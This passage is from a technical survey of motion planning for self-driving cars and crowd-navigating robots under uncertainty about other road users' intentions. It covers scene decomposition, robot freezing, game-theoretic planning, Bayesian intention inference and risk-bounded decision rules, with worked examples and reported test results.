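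In a *multiple-environment POMDP*, both the environment and parts of the state are hidden. Brice and colleagues proved that planning over a fixed number of steps in this setting is also PSPACE-complete, as it is for a POMDP with one environment. Their program keeps a separate belief for each environment and deletes an environment when an observation rules it out. It was much faster than the only earlier program on standard test problems in which robots search for rocks or navigate buildings. The largest problem it solved had 574 states, and planning five steps took 13 minutes. Its longest plan had seven steps, for a problem with 32 states, and took two and a half minutes.

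The number of steps was the main obstacle. At ten decisions per second, seven steps cover 0.7 seconds of driving. The comparison is rough because more is hidden in the test problems than at the crossroads. Still, exact methods of this kind are far from running on a car in traffic.

### Splitting a junction into small scenes

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, avoided multiplying together the states of every road user in a large scene by computing an exact table for a small scene and reusing it. The ego vehicle must turn left at a T-junction. The small scene contains the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian. With positions in steps of 2 m and speeds in steps of 2 m/s, it has about 23 million states. The companion paper that treated the car and the pedestrian separately used a grid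 with 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, for a product of 23.5 million.

Neither paper models hidden intentions. The companion paper treats the other car's route as known. The later one represents uncertain behaviour as random variation in the other car's acceleration and mentions intentions only as a possible extension. The problem size of 23 million, for two other road users, therefore doesn't account for keeping track of what the planner knows about their paths.

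Before the ego vehicle drives, a program called a *model checker* goes through the table. For each state and action, it computes the probability that the vehicle reaches its goal without a collision if it drives as safely as possible afterwards. On the road, the ego vehicle may use only actions whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Among these, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation picks the one that should get the vehicle across fastest. If no action is above the threshold, the vehicle takes the safest one.

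For a busier junction, the software divides the traffic into every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It evaluates each action in each of these scenes and keeps the lowest result:

$$P(a) = \min_i P_i(a).$$

Bouton and colleagues call this *scene decomposition*. With seven cars, three pedestrians and one obstacle, it needs 21 evaluations per action, while a single table for all of them would have about $10^{29}$ states. The software also adds an imaginary car and pedestrian, both marked as absent, so that it always allows for road users it cannot see. With one pedestrian and up to seven cars, the planner could make ten decisions a second. For more cars, Bouton and colleagues suggest deciding less often or computing in parallel.

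Taking the lowest result may be too cautious in a crowd, as Bouton and colleagues note, but it can also be too optimistic. If the ego vehicle has a 0.999 chance of getting through each of ten unrelated scenes, its chance of getting through all ten is about 0.99, but the minimum is still 0.999. The problem with single actions applies here too, because the best continuation in one scene may cause a crash in another. The advantage of this method over checking each road user separately is that a scene with both a car and a pedestrian includes the car yielding to the pedestrian.

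The companion paper gives the clearest figures on the model checker's contribution, from 10,000 simulated left turns with one car and one pedestrian.

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Neural network alone | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00% | 87 |
| Neural network choosing among permitted actions | 0.00% | 28 |

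Even random choices caused no collisions, so the safety came from the model checker and the network contributed speed. Safety added about six steps compared with the unrestricted network. But the simulated car and pedestrian followed the model the checker had used. The absence of collisions therefore confirms that the calculation worked, and is little evidence of how safe the car would be around drivers who behave differently.

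The later paper reports 10,000 simulations in each of five situations, with noisy sensors and obstructed views in some of them. The policies restricted by the model checker again had no collisions. With only one or two other road users, all the policies took about the same time. In a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, the networks crossed about twice as fast as the hand-written rules, and the restricted network was nearly as fast as the unrestricted one.

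### Considering fewer plans or fewer scenarios

A planner can also stop looking for the best possible policy and compare a small number of reasonable ones. The effect on safety depends on what it leaves out. Let $\Pi'$ be a smaller set of policies and $G'$ a shorter list of scenarios. Then

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi'}\max_{g\in G} J(\pi,g)\ \ge\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_{g\in G} J(\pi,g), \qquad \max_{g\in G'} J(\pi,g)\ \le\ \max_{g\in G} J(\pi,g).$$

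Leaving out policies can only raise the worst-case cost, and the planner has computed that cost for the policy it chooses, so the car may be slower than it could be. Leaving out scenarios is more dangerous because it can make a policy look better than it is, and the car may crash in a scenario that was left out.

*Multi-policy decision-making* (MPDM), by Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues, simplifies planning mainly by limiting the policies considered. It gives the ego vehicle a short list of complete driving behaviours. On a motorway, the three behaviours are following the lane, changing left and changing right. Each behaviour is a controller that keeps responding to the cars around it, so the planner does not have to choose every acceleration and steering angle. About once a second, the planner simulates each behaviour ten seconds ahead in quarter-second steps, with the other cars following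 behaviours from the same list, and selects the one with the highest expected reward.

If the planner simulated every combination for two other cars, it would need 3 × 9 = 27 simulations of 40 steps each. Cunningham and colleagues instead sample the other drivers' behaviours according to how likely each seems from their cars' movements so far. They tested the system on a real car that started in the right lane of a three-lane road behind two others. One of these moved to the centre lane and then to the left. The test car stayed behind the slower car until the other began to leave the centre lane, then moved out and passed both.

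Each simulation keeps the same behaviour for the whole ten seconds. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some scenarios, but do not consider it a major obstacle for behaviours as general as theirs. The car can still switch behaviours at the next selection. However, the planner ignores this option when it compares behaviours, so it may reject a lane change that is worth trying because the car could abandon it.

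Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *EPSILON* and allow at most one change of behaviour within each plan. Their plans consist of five one-second stages. The first stage keeps the current behaviour, and each of the other four can use any of nine behaviours, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 possible sequences. The limit of one change reduces these to 33. Ding and colleagues justify the limit by observing that human drivers rarely switch back and forth within a single decision.

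A method called *conditional focused branching* reduces the number of scenarios. For each plan, the software first simulates the possible trajectories of every nearby car without modelling how the cars react, and uses simple safety rules to pick out those that might interfere. It then simulates every combination of intentions for these cars and assumes the most likely intention for the rest. If there are eight cars with three possible paths each, and two of the cars might interfere, there are nine scenarios instead of 6,561. The selection differs from plan to plan because a car that is irrelevant to a change into the left lane may be important for a change into the right lane.

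The first step uses a version of the separate checks described earlier to decide which cars need a joint simulation, so it has the same weakness. It may miss a car that becomes dangerous only because another car brakes in front of it, and the planner then ignores the missed car's less likely paths.

Each scenario also keeps the other drivers' intentions fixed for the full five seconds. Updating the planner's belief during the simulation would again make the number of cases grow exponentially, and Ding and colleagues found the forecasts satisfactory without these updates. As a result, the planner does not compare plans by how much they would let it learn about the other drivers.

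EPSILON was fast enough to drive a real car in dense city traffic, without a detailed stored map. It averages the scenarios according to their probabilities, so it is not a worst-case planner. Replacing the average with a maximum would not make it one, because the guarantee would still leave out the unlikely paths of every car that the first check had dismissed.

Ding and colleagues rely on separate safeguards for drivers who don't behave as forecast. In the simulations, the software overrides any command that breaks the RSS rules on distance and braking. Before the car carries out a plan, the software also looks for a second plan that has passed the safety checks, such as cancelling a lane change and returning to the original lane. If no plan is safe, the car warns its driver and triggers emergency braking.

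## Why a planner that expects the worst may stop moving

At the crossroads, Car B alone delays the ego vehicle by at most 3.3 seconds, but a steady stream of similar cars can keep the ego vehicle waiting at the yield sign for as long as the stream lasts.

Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped at the edge of the crossing area. Cars approach from the left at 10 m/s, one every 5 seconds, and each may go straight or turn right. The ego vehicle has to drive 13 m to clear the area, which takes 3.6 seconds from a standstill at 2 m/s². The area must also be empty for one second before and one second after, which makes 5.6 seconds in total. A car that goes straight occupies the area for 1.3 seconds, so two such cars must be at least 6.9 seconds apart for the ego vehicle to cross between them.

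A planner that knew every driver's intention would cross at the first right turn, because the cars before and after the turning car are 10 seconds apart. The worst-case planner has to wait until the turning car has steered out of its lane. By then that car has slowed for the corner and lost 1.7 seconds, so the next car is only 3.3 seconds away. The ego vehicle needs 4.6 seconds to cross with a second to spare, so it stays where it is, and the same thing happens at the next right turn. It waits as if every driver will go straight, although if half the drivers turn right, the chance that ten in a row go straight is about one in a thousand.

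Engineers call this failure *freezing*. The planner judges every movement unsafe, so the vehicle stops or hesitates without need. Freezing becomes more likely as the planner considers more agents or more possible paths for each one. A safe plan must stay clear of every agent on every listed path, so each addition can rule out plans but never add any. For example, cars from the left and the right have to leave a gap at the same moment. Eventually, the only plan left may be to stay put.

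A longer planning horizon has a similar effect, because the other cars' possible positions spread out with time. The spacing the ego vehicle needs depends on what the next car might do during the crossing:

| Assumption about the next car | Required spacing |
|---|---|
| Holds 10 m/s | 6.9 s |
| May accelerate at 4 m/s² for one second | 8.5 s |
| May accelerate at 4 m/s² up to 55 km/h | 9.0 s |

If cars arrive at random, one every 5 seconds on average, about 25 percent of the gaps between them are longer than 6.9 seconds and 17 percent are longer than 9.0 seconds.

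### Why better prediction may not be enough

In the example, the ego vehicle freezes because it doesn't know who will turn, so better prediction looks like the obvious remedy. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, argued that this remedy fails in crowds. They studied small robots that have to cross rooms full of walking people, and concluded that errors in predicting individuals have little to do with freezing. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the argument in full:

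1. The robot predicts each person's trajectory separately and treats it as fixed, so nothing the robot does changes where people go.
2. Suppose the predictions are perfect. The robot then only has to find the cheapest route through the space that people leave free. The cost of a route is its length plus penalties for collisions.
3. The room stays the same size. As more people walk through it, their trajectories fill it, and the cost of the best remaining route keeps rising.
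4. Uncertainty makes this worse, because the robot also has to avoid places where people might go but don't.
5. Replanning doesn't help, because at each replanning the robot still knows less about the future than perfect prediction would tell it.

A robot that predicts each person separately will therefore freeze once the crowd is dense enough. Better predictions only raise the density at which this happens.

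The argument also applies to worst-case planners, because a robot that has no acceptable route even with perfect predictions cannot gain one by preparing for more scenarios.

The third step is slightly too strong. An extra person raises the cost only if they are in the way of the best route, and a robot that can wait may get through when the crowd thins out. So the argument shows only that the robot freezes while the crowd stays dense.

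People nevertheless cross dense crowds all the time. According to Trautman, they can do so because they make room for one another. In a video from outside a university building in Zurich, pedestrians walking side by side move apart to let someone coming the other way pass between them. A robot that expects them to stay side by side finds no gap and takes a long detour.

Trautman and Krause therefore predict the robot and the people together. Their model starts with separate forecasts for everyone, including the robot, and multiplies the probability of each combination of trajectories by a factor for every pair of walkers at every time step:

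$$1-\alpha\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and drops to $1-\alpha$ when they meet, which makes near-collisions less probable. The robot looks for the most probable combination of trajectories, in which the people's trajectories may bend too, and follows its own.

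### Tests in crowds

Trautman first tried the model on the Zurich video. In ten scenes, the software planned a route through the recorded crowd from a real pedestrian's starting point to their destination. Its routes averaged 370 pixels in length, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted each person's path separately. But the recorded crowd was making room for the pedestrian, so the test shows only that the software can predict such openings.

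Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, then tested a real wheeled robot on a 6 m course through a busy university cafeteria, collecting 488 runs over about three months. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. If the robot came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

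| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Models cooperation and people's likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but its steering was not precise enough for that, so its caution made it less safe. It had a better model of individual destinations than the simpler cooperative planner and still did much worse, which supports Trautman and Krause. But adding destinations to the cooperative planner reduced unsafe runs by another third, so individual prediction also helped.

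The researchers also tested a planner that drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision became too likely. It was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stood still until the crowd thinned.

The operator's presence probably influenced how people behaved. The robot's appearance mattered too, because people can make room only for a robot they have seen. The first version was a laptop and a camera on a low base, and diners barely noticed it once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

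Later researchers have reduced freezing in other ways. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network that learns to coordinate with people by trial and error, without a hand-written model of cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) does not assume that people will cooperate. It predicts where nearby pedestrians could soon box the robot in and steers around that area early. The paper reports over 80 percent less freezing than with earlier methods, but the method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. Beyond a certain density, the researchers consider freezing hard to avoid unless people cooperate.

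Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated denser crowds, with 11 to 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m square. They trained a neural network with up to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21, in 500 runs at each density. A run counted as a safe success if the robot reached its destination without touching anyone. They compared the network with ORCA, a geometric method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. With 11 pedestrians, the network succeeded safely in 96.2 percent of runs and ORCA in 95.2 percent. With 21 pedestrians, the network succeeded safely in 86.4 percent and ORCA in 74.8 percent.

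ORCA assumes cooperation and received everyone's exact position and speed, yet it froze more often as the crowd grew, so assuming cooperation does not always prevent freezing. The network was stationary less than 1 percent of the time and nearly always reached its destination, so most of its failures were collisions. With 21 pedestrians, it touched someone in about one run in eight, which might be tolerable for a slow indoor robot but not for a car.

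### Whether the argument holds on roads

A road can fill up just as a room can. If every car in the stream goes straight, there is no gap, and even perfect prediction cannot help the ego vehicle move. If some cars turn right, a planner with perfect prediction can go as soon as the first one turns. The claim that individual prediction has little to do with freezing therefore fits a packed motorway better than a junction where many cars turn off.

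Unlike people in a cafeteria, the ego vehicle at the crossroads must yield to others. Schulz and colleagues found that drivers with priority typically ignored other cars approaching the junction, so a planner may have little cooperation to model there. Merging is different, because drivers in slow, dense traffic often let others in. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) gives as its standard example a self-driving car that cannot merge because its planner does not foresee that others will make space.

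Making room is also harder for a driver, who usually has to brake or change lanes, than for a pedestrian, who can just turn a shoulder. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out one second after a car in the stream has cleared the area. The next car is 27 m away, and its driver would have to brake at 3 m/s² to about half speed to leave the required margin. Many drivers would do that if they had to, but few would expect to have to do it for a car at a yield sign.

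Mistakes are more serious at higher speeds. The cafeteria robot could stop from full speed in half a second, so it could move towards people, see whether they made room and stop if they did not. Trautman's model accounts for this by giving observations more weight, relative to the assumption of cooperation, as the robot gets closer to someone who isn't moving aside. The ego vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so it has to decide much earlier, and with less evidence, whether to rely on the other driver.

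### Planning for the other driver's reaction

The main remedy for freezing on roads is to include the other driver's reaction in the plan. In *game-theoretic planning*, the software gives each driver a cost function that penalizes such things as delay, hard braking and leaving the lane. It then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of trajectories, one per car, in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. The ego vehicle follows its trajectory from that set. In a merge, the equilibrium may include the other car slowing down slightly, because its driver's cost function penalizes a collision more than slowing down.

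The basic method assumes that the planner knows what the other drivers want. Laine and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a copy of the other car for each hypothesis about its driver's intention, such as changing lane or staying in lane. Each copy has its own cost function. Formally, only the copies have to avoid collisions, but the ego vehicle's cost includes the trouble it causes them:

$$\bar L_E = L_E + \sum_{i,k} \frac{p_{i,k}}{1-p_{i,k}}\, L_{i,k}.$$

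Here $L_E$ is the ego vehicle's own cost, $L_{i,k}$ is the cost of agent $i$ under hypothesis $k$, and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of that hypothesis. At a probability of 0.9, the copy's cost counts nine times as much as the ego vehicle's own, so the ego vehicle keeps out of its way. At 0.1 it counts one ninth as much, and the copy does most of the avoiding. In one simulation, the ego vehicle passes a line of slow cars, one of which may pull out. The ego vehicle drives past at full speed if the car is very unlikely to pull out, and slows down to let it in if the car is nearly certain to do so. A worst-case planner would slow down in both cases.

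Laine and colleagues' prototype took between 2 and 31 seconds to find a solution, far too long for driving. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), Huang, Xie and colleagues sped up the calculation by turning the game into a single optimization problem, which they could split up and solve in parallel. At a simulated junction with two other cars, the calculation took between 0.06 and 0.18 seconds on a server, depending on the number of intentions.

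They then tested how much it helps to consider several intentions. Each of the two other cars wanted to cross either quickly or slowly, and the ego vehicle knew only the probabilities of these intentions. The researchers drew 100 starting situations and five sets of actual intentions for each, then ran a 10-second simulation of each of the 500 cases. Some versions of the planner also updated the probabilities as the cars moved.

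| Planner | Average closest distance | Average deviation from intended speed | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely intention only | 2.39 m | 0.57 m/s | 0.99 m/s² |
| All intentions, weighted by probability | 2.83 m | 0.52 m/s | 0.87 m/s² |
| Most likely intention, updated | 2.87 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.84 m/s² |
| All intentions, updated | 2.95 m | 0.48 m/s | 0.82 m/s² |

Considering all the intentions gave the ego vehicle more room and kept it closer to its intended speed. Updating the probabilities helped about as much. However, the simulated drivers knew everyone's intentions and followed the equilibrium, so they cooperated by design. The comparison also did not include a worst-case planner, and a few very close calls may not show up in an average closest distance.

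### When the other driver does not yield

A plan that relies on another driver yielding fails if the driver doesn't. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, the self-driving car estimated a 51 percent chance that each of two other cars would go slowly. The planner that considered only the most likely intention tried to cross in front of both, but both drove fast, and there was a collision. The planner that weighed both intentions crossed safely.

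Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, describe a similar risk on a motorway. The car ahead signals that it will move over, and the car behind accelerates to pass it. If the car ahead then stays in its lane, the car behind may not be able to react in time.

The stream of traffic at the crossroads leaves even less room for error. If the ego vehicle pulls out and the next driver keeps going at 10 m/s, that driver's car reaches the crossing area after 2.7 seconds. By then the front of the ego vehicle is 7.3 m into the 8 m long area, so it is in the other car's way.

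Trautman warns against the same mistake in crowds, where a robot that assumes everyone will give way would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Laine and colleagues acknowledge that leaving collision avoidance to other drivers is risky, but their formula still relies on those drivers when a hypothesis is unlikely. If the ego vehicle gives a lane change a probability of 1 percent, it almost ignores the copy of the other car that changes lane. On a busy road, it will meet many drivers who do something it had given a probability of 1 percent.

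A planner can limit this risk by relying on cooperation only while it still has a safe fallback, such as Pek's fail-safe trajectory. On the ramp, the ego vehicle can wait for Car C's driver to make room as long as it can still brake and merge behind Car C. At the yield sign, the ego vehicle has no such fallback because it blocks the main road almost as soon as it starts to move.

### What excess caution costs

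Hesitation can also cause crashes. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² for a car that then turns off. A driver following 8 m behind takes one second to react and brakes equally hard. The ego vehicle has just stopped when the following car hits it at about 14 km/h. The follower would probably be blamed for driving too close, but the ego vehicle did not need to brake.

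Two cautious vehicles can also block each other. If they meet where neither has clear priority, and each planner allows for the other pulling out, neither moves. This *deadlock* lasts until one planner's assumptions change or a person steps in.

A vehicle that stops for no visible reason also confuses people. Trautman and colleagues observed that people cannot tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them to pass. Their cooperative robot turned on the spot while it searched for a way through, which made its intention easier to read. The turning also gave one diner the idea of moving along with the robot to stay in front of it. Drivers who learn that a car always gives way could likewise take advantage of it.

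### Measuring safety and progress

Because a parked car never drives into anyone, a collision count means little without a measure of progress. Researchers usually run a planner many times and report at least two of these figures:

$$\text{collision rate} = \frac{\text{runs with a collision}}{\text{all runs}}, \qquad \text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{runs that reach the goal in the time allowed}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

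*Time to goal* is the time from the start of a run to arrival. Its average usually covers only completed runs, so a planner that freezes and fails to finish the hardest 40 runs out of 100 may have a better average than one that finishes all of them. Similarly, in the cafeteria tests, the planner that stopped in dense crowds has no results above an average density of 0.55 people per square metre, because the crowd always thinned while it waited.

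The safe success rate that Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal used conveniently combines collisions and completion in one number, but it counts a crash the same as a run that times out. Measuring small collision rates also takes many runs. If a planner has no collisions in 500 runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

*Freezing rate* is the share of time a vehicle spends nearly stationary. Most of that time is wasted in an open room, but a car at a yield sign is often right to wait. To separate necessary from unnecessary waiting, a tester can rerun the scene with a planner that knows the other drivers' intentions and compare the times. The difference averages 1.65 seconds for a single Car B that turns right half the time.

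## Inferring a driver's path and weighing it by probability

The ego vehicle loses an average of 1.65 seconds because it does not know where Car B is going. It can recover part of that time by watching how Car B moves. It can rule out a path once Car B's movement has made that path impossible, or it can keep every path and adjust the probability it gives to each.

### Striking paths off the list

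Strict elimination maintains the consistent set $C$, the paths that Car B's movements have not yet ruled out. After each new observation $o$, the set becomes

$$C' = \{\,g \in C \;:\; o \text{ is possible on path } g\,\}.$$

If Car B holds 10 m/s for 2.95 seconds, it is too close to the corner to turn right, so that path can be ruled out. This doesn't help the ego vehicle, because the right turn is harmless and the ego vehicle's last braking point came 1.2 seconds earlier. The ego vehicle can go first only if the straight path is ruled out. If Car B turns, braking evenly for the corner, it starts to steer out of its lane after 5.7 seconds. Under the worst-case plan, the ego vehicle enters the junction at 6.3 seconds, so ruling out paths recovers at most 0.6 of the 3.3 seconds lost.

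How reliably the planner can rule out a path depends on the limits it assumes for the other car. If Car B can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, it needs only 5.25 m to slow for the corner, so the planner must keep the right turn as a possibility for longer. A speed reading that is 1 m/s too high could also make a turn look impossible, and a planner that assumes drivers never change paths would not restore it. The planner should therefore rule out a path only if it would be impossible even after allowing for the sensor's maximum known error.

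### Updating the probabilities

Strict elimination ignores early slowing, because it rules nothing out, but Bayes' rule can use it as evidence of a turn. The planner multiplies the old probability $b(g)$ of each path by the probability of the new observation on that path, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$b'(g) = \frac{\Pr(o\mid g)\,b(g)}{\sum_h \Pr(o\mid h)\,b(h)}.$$

Suppose past traffic at the junction gives Car B a 70 percent chance of going straight and a 30 percent chance of turning right. The software then measures that Car B has slowed, which is nine times as likely if the driver is turning. The weights become 0.7 for going straight and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for turning, so the probability of a turn rises to 2.7/3.4, or about 79 percent. A second reading of the same kind raises it to 97 percent.

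The factor of nine depends on a model of how people drive. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, Hubmann compares a car's speed with the normal speed on each route at that point, and its position with the position expected on that route. For the speed difference, Hubmann uses a bell curve with a spread of about 2 m/s. Near a corner where turning cars travel at 4 m/s and others at 10, a car at 5.5 m/s is then about nine times more likely to be turning. With a spread of 3 m/s, the same speed would favour the turn by a factor of only 2.7. Hubmann set the spread by hand, but notes that software could learn it from recorded driving.

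Multiplying by nine again for the second reading assumes that the reading is new evidence, which it usually isn't. A driver who is braking now will almost certainly still be braking a tenth of a second later, whatever the reason. Software that reads the speed ten times a second and multiplies by nine each time would reach odds of two million to one in favour of a turn within 0.7 seconds, from a single touch of the brakes.

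The driver may also be slowing for some other reason, such as looking for a street name. Suppose that of every 100 drivers, 30 turn right and 70 go straight, and that 7 of those 70 hesitate first, slowing exactly as a turning driver does. The planner cannot distinguish these 7 from the 30 by their slowing, so however many readings it collects, the probability of a turn never rises above 30/37, or 81 percent. A planner that models only "straight" and "right turn" would soon be practically certain that a slowing driver will turn, and it would be wrong about one time in five.

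In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) had people steer an oncoming car in a driving simulator 100 times, either driving on or slowing to yield. From the recordings they computed an average track for each manoeuvre and the spread around it. Their program compared a car's recent positions with these tracks and identified the right manoeuvre 96 percent of the time. Most errors came from mistaking a car that was driving on, but moved slowly for a few moments, for one that was yielding. The program multiplies the probabilities of successive positions as if they were independent, which probably makes it overconfident in these cases.

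### Four rules for acting on a belief

The ego vehicle needs more than a belief to decide what to do. Let $q$ be the probability that Car B goes straight. Suppose the ego vehicle crashes if it goes first and Car B goes straight, loses no time if it goes first and Car B turns, and loses 3.3 seconds if it waits.

The *expected-cost* rule picks the option with the lower average cost. If a crash costs as much as a million seconds of delay, the ego vehicle goes first only when

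$$q \times 1{,}000{,}000 < 3.3,$$

so the chance of "straight" has to fall below about 3 in a million. From a starting point of 70 percent, this takes seven independent readings of slowing. A million seconds is less than twelve days, which seems a low price for a crash that could injure someone, and a higher price would demand still more evidence.

With a *chance constraint*, the planner chooses the fastest plan that keeps the probability of a collision under a cap. Bouton's safety threshold for single actions works in much the same way. The cap is easy to state, but it treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. It also applies to each encounter separately, so a car that reached a 0.1 percent cap at each of 20 junctions a day would have a collision about every 50 days.

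*Conditional value at risk* is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. If a crash costs $K$, going first has a conditional value at risk of

$$K \times \min(1,\ q/\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, any path with a positive probability eventually counts in full, which is the worst-case rule. An engineer can therefore adjust how cautious the car is by choosing $\alpha$.

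| Rule | Chance of "straight" at which the ego vehicle goes first | Independent readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability capped at 1% | Up to 1 in 100 | 3 |
| Collision probability capped at 0.1% | Up to 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| Expected cost | Below 3.3 in a million | 7 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | Below 3.3 in 100 million | 9 |
| Worst case | Only when "straight" is impossible | No number is enough |

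At the last point where the ego vehicle can brake in time, a driver who is braking evenly for the corner has slowed by less than 2 m/s. The ego vehicle has taken about seventeen readings by then, but they are equivalent to perhaps two or three independent ones. With so little evidence about the driver's path, the expected-cost rule makes the same choice as the worst-case rule in nearly every approach to this junction if crashes are penalized heavily.

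Probabilities make more difference when a wrong guess does little harm. If the worst outcome is a hard stop, and the passengers would accept ten seconds of delay to avoid it, then by the same calculation the ego vehicle can carry on whenever the chance of "straight" is below one in three. A single reading is enough, because it leaves that chance at 21 percent.

Huang and colleagues combined their manoeuvre recognition with a limit on the probability of a near collision. They ran 1,000 trials in each of two simulated situations. In one, the ego vehicle turned left across the path of an oncoming car. In the other, it tried to get past three slower cars on a two-lane road.

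| Planner | Left turns without a collision | Average time | Lane-change runs without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives each manoeuvre the same probability | 100% | 9.60 s | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Assumes the convenient manoeuvre | 56.8% | 4.80 s | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| Turns once the oncoming car brakes | 82.1% | 8.87 s | not tested | not tested |
| Updated belief, cap of 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s | 100% | 24.67 s |
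| Updated belief, cap of 1% | not reported | not reported | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

The planner in the first row keeps waiting even when the oncoming car is yielding, so it behaves much like a worst-case planner. Compared with it, the planner that updates its belief took about 10 percent less time in the left turn and 8 percent less in the lane changes, without more collisions. The fixed trigger in the third row is a poor substitute because some drivers brake slightly and then drive on. The savings are modest, and they come from tests with simulated drivers who chose only between manoeuvres that the program had learned.

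Collision probabilities this small are hard to calculate while driving. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernhard's doctoral thesis from Munich, instead caps the share of time the car may spend breaking a safe-distance rule such as RSS. Human drivers often break such rules to keep dense traffic moving, so the cap can be compared with how often they do. Bernhard intends the method for speeds below 50 km/h, where crashes are less severe. In simulated dense traffic it did better than other planners that model drivers' reactions, but capping rule-breaking limits collision risk only indirectly.

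### Planners that expect to learn

All four rules choose based on the current belief. A POMDP planner also calculates how that belief may change, so it can value a plan that leaves time to gather more information.

Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues (2013), in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, made this practical for small problems. They use one movement model for each possible intention and treat the intention as the only hidden quantity. At the crossroads, a general POMDP planner would assign a probability to each of the 480,000 combinations of position, speed and path. If only Car B's path is hidden, the planner needs just two probabilities for each visible situation, because the third follows from the other two.

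The method was tested in simulation and on a robot golf cart that met pedestrians with unknown destinations. The cart also crossed a junction without signals, where the hidden quantity was how cautious the other driver was. The POMDP policy was safer and faster than two common alternatives. One stopped whenever a pedestrian came close. The other updated the same belief by Bayes' rule but then acted as though the most likely destination were certain. The second comparison is more informative because the two planners differed only in how they used that belief.

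That method computes the whole policy before the drive. *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) instead describes a planner that works during the drive, starting from the current belief, so the vehicle can cope with many pedestrians at once. Hubmann points out that their vehicle moves slowly and can reach a safe state quickly, which makes mistakes easier to correct.

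Hubmann applied the same approach to junctions at ordinary urban speeds. The planner takes 200 milliseconds to sample possible futures, each of which puts every other car on one of its possible paths, and builds a policy for the next 8 to 10 seconds. Simulated drivers follow the car ahead and slow down a little for a likely conflict, with random variation in their behavior.

In one simulation, the ego vehicle turns left into a main road. A car from the left may either turn right or block the turn by going straight. Another car approaches from the right, and the ego vehicle would ideally merge ahead of it. Hubmann compared three planners. An *open-loop* planner chose one fixed trajectory that avoided all the predicted movements. An all-knowing planner had advance information that the car from the left would turn right. The POMDP planner had to infer this.

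The POMDP planner approached at normal speed. After 9 seconds its estimate of the other car's route was still uncertain, so it slowed slightly, which kept both options open and gave it more time to observe. After about 12 seconds the estimate was certain enough for it to merge ahead of the car from the right, nearly as smoothly as the planner with full information. The open-loop planner slowed early and missed the gap. Hubmann found similar results at a larger junction, where three other cars had ten possible routes between them.

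These are single simulated runs, so they show how the planner behaves but not how often it crashes. Hubmann's settings also give a crash a surprisingly small penalty. A collision adds 10,000 points, and each second spent 1 m/s below the desired speed adds 100. On a road with a desired speed of 10 m/s, a collision therefore counts the same as standing still for ten seconds. At the crossroads, a rule that minimises the expected penalty would let the ego vehicle go first at a one-in-three chance of "straight". These penalties may work for comparing manoeuvres in simulation, but a real car would need a separate safety check.

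Sampling can also miss rare paths. A planner that draws 10,000 possible futures has about a 1 percent chance of drawing a path with a probability of one in a million. If it doesn't draw that path, it plans as though the path did not exist, however severe the crash would be. Bernhard's planner reduces this problem by simulating the other drivers' most harmful actions first.

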